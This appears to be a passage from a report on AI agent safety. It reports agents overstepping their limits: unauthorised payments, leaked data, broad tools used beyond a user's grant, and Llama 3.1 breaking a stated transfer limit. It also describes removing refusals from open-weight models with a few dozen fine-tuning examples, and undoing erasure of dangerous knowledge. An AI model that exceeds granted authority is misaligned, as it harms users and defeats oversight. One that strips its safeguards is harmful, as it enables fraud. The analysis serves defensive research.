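Li and Zhao go further, and argue in their June 2026 paper that training can't make an agent's actions safe at all. If auth(*a*) is the authority that an action *a* uses and *A* is the authority the user granted, then the action stays within bounds only if

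auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*

meaning that everything the action uses is part of what the user granted. Suppose a customer of the furniture retailer asks for help with one order, and the assistant uses a tool that opens every order on the account. The reply may be perfect, but the assistant has gone beyond what the customer allowed.

Their reason is that training can teach the model only the outward signs of a bad action, because the text it reads contains neither the permission granted nor proof of who gave the instruction. They would put the check in outside software that has a record of the permission. They add that developers could then remove defences from the model, since these make it worse at harmless work.

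Li and Zhao support this with results from frontier models that had no special training against injection and faced no attacker. The strongest model chose the wrong tool for more than a third of requests, and agents used only the authority they needed throughout in under 15% of cases. Li and Zhao blame the design of the tools. Broad tools are easier to call because they often work without details that narrow tools require, such as a folder name.

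The best evidence against the strong form of their claim comes from OpenAI, which tested agents on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. It also ran the tests with a written policy in the model's input on when to ask the user for approval.

| Tasks with an unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
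|---|---|---|
| Without the written policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the written policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The large improvement in the top row suggests that training can teach a model restraint even without a record of the permissions it was given. A model can presumably learn what people usually allow, such as that a request for a summary doesn't authorise a payment. The older model's results also show that an operator can include at least some of the permissions in the input.

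OpenAI ran these tests itself, and every task had a safe way to finish. Even so, 3% is still a lot for an agent that handles money, and Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the tests that checked for them, even with the policy. Training can make such mistakes rarer, but a payment limit in the bank's software blocks every payment above it.

Missing information also can't fully explain why agents overstep. In the money transfer tests by Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 was given the limit in its instructions but still often broke it or tried to. This supports Li and Zhao's remedy more than their explanation of the problem.

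Moving the check outside the model doesn't supply the missing information either. Somebody still has to write down what the user authorised, and Li and Zhao list this first among their open problems for tasks without a fixed scope. Once it is written down, the platform can show it to the model too. The main advantage of an outside check is then that it enforces the limit, and a fixed rule does so even if a persuasive email leads the model to exceed it.

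Li and Zhao's remedy also does little against misuse. A fraudster who runs an agent on his own email account can grant it full authority over that account. Every scam message it sends is then authorized, although the victims never agreed to the grant. Stopping the messages requires judging what they are for, which only the model or a classifier can do. Li and Zhao accept that training is the right tool when the harm is in the text itself. Their case for removing defences from the model therefore holds, at most, for crude training against prompt injection, and not for the training that makes a model decline to write the scam.

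### Models that anyone can download

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use any guardrails and can also train away its refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. It points out that some closed models share this weakness because their developers let customers fine-tune them, and that researchers had removed refusals from OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the customer's training examples and keep running its own classifiers on the fine-tuned model, neither of which is possible once people have downloaded the weights.

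Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), methods meant to erase dangerous knowledge have often only hidden it, and training on as few as ten unrelated examples has sometimes defeated them. Even when the erasure works, a user may be able to supply the missing facts in the prompt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the best of these methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training, far fewer than it takes to build a model.

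Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to give longer-lasting protection. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this protects open-weight models more robustly, though it describes the available techniques as immature overall. How well filtering works probably depends on the subject. Moonshot's filtering only modestly reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but specialised laboratory knowledge may be harder for a model to reconstruct.

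Developers seldom publish the results of trying to retrain their open models for harmful uses, so it is hard to know how much protection any particular model keeps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Outsiders can run the test after release, but by then nobody can withdraw the model.

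Open-weight models still have some protection against misuse. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, so a model's default refusals still stop casual misuse. A company that hosts an open-weight model can also put guardrails on its own service. Neither defence does much to stop a determined fraudster who retrains a downloaded model on his own computer. He can generate as many fake bank messages as he wants, and the remaining defences are the victim's email provider and the bank's checks on unusual payments.
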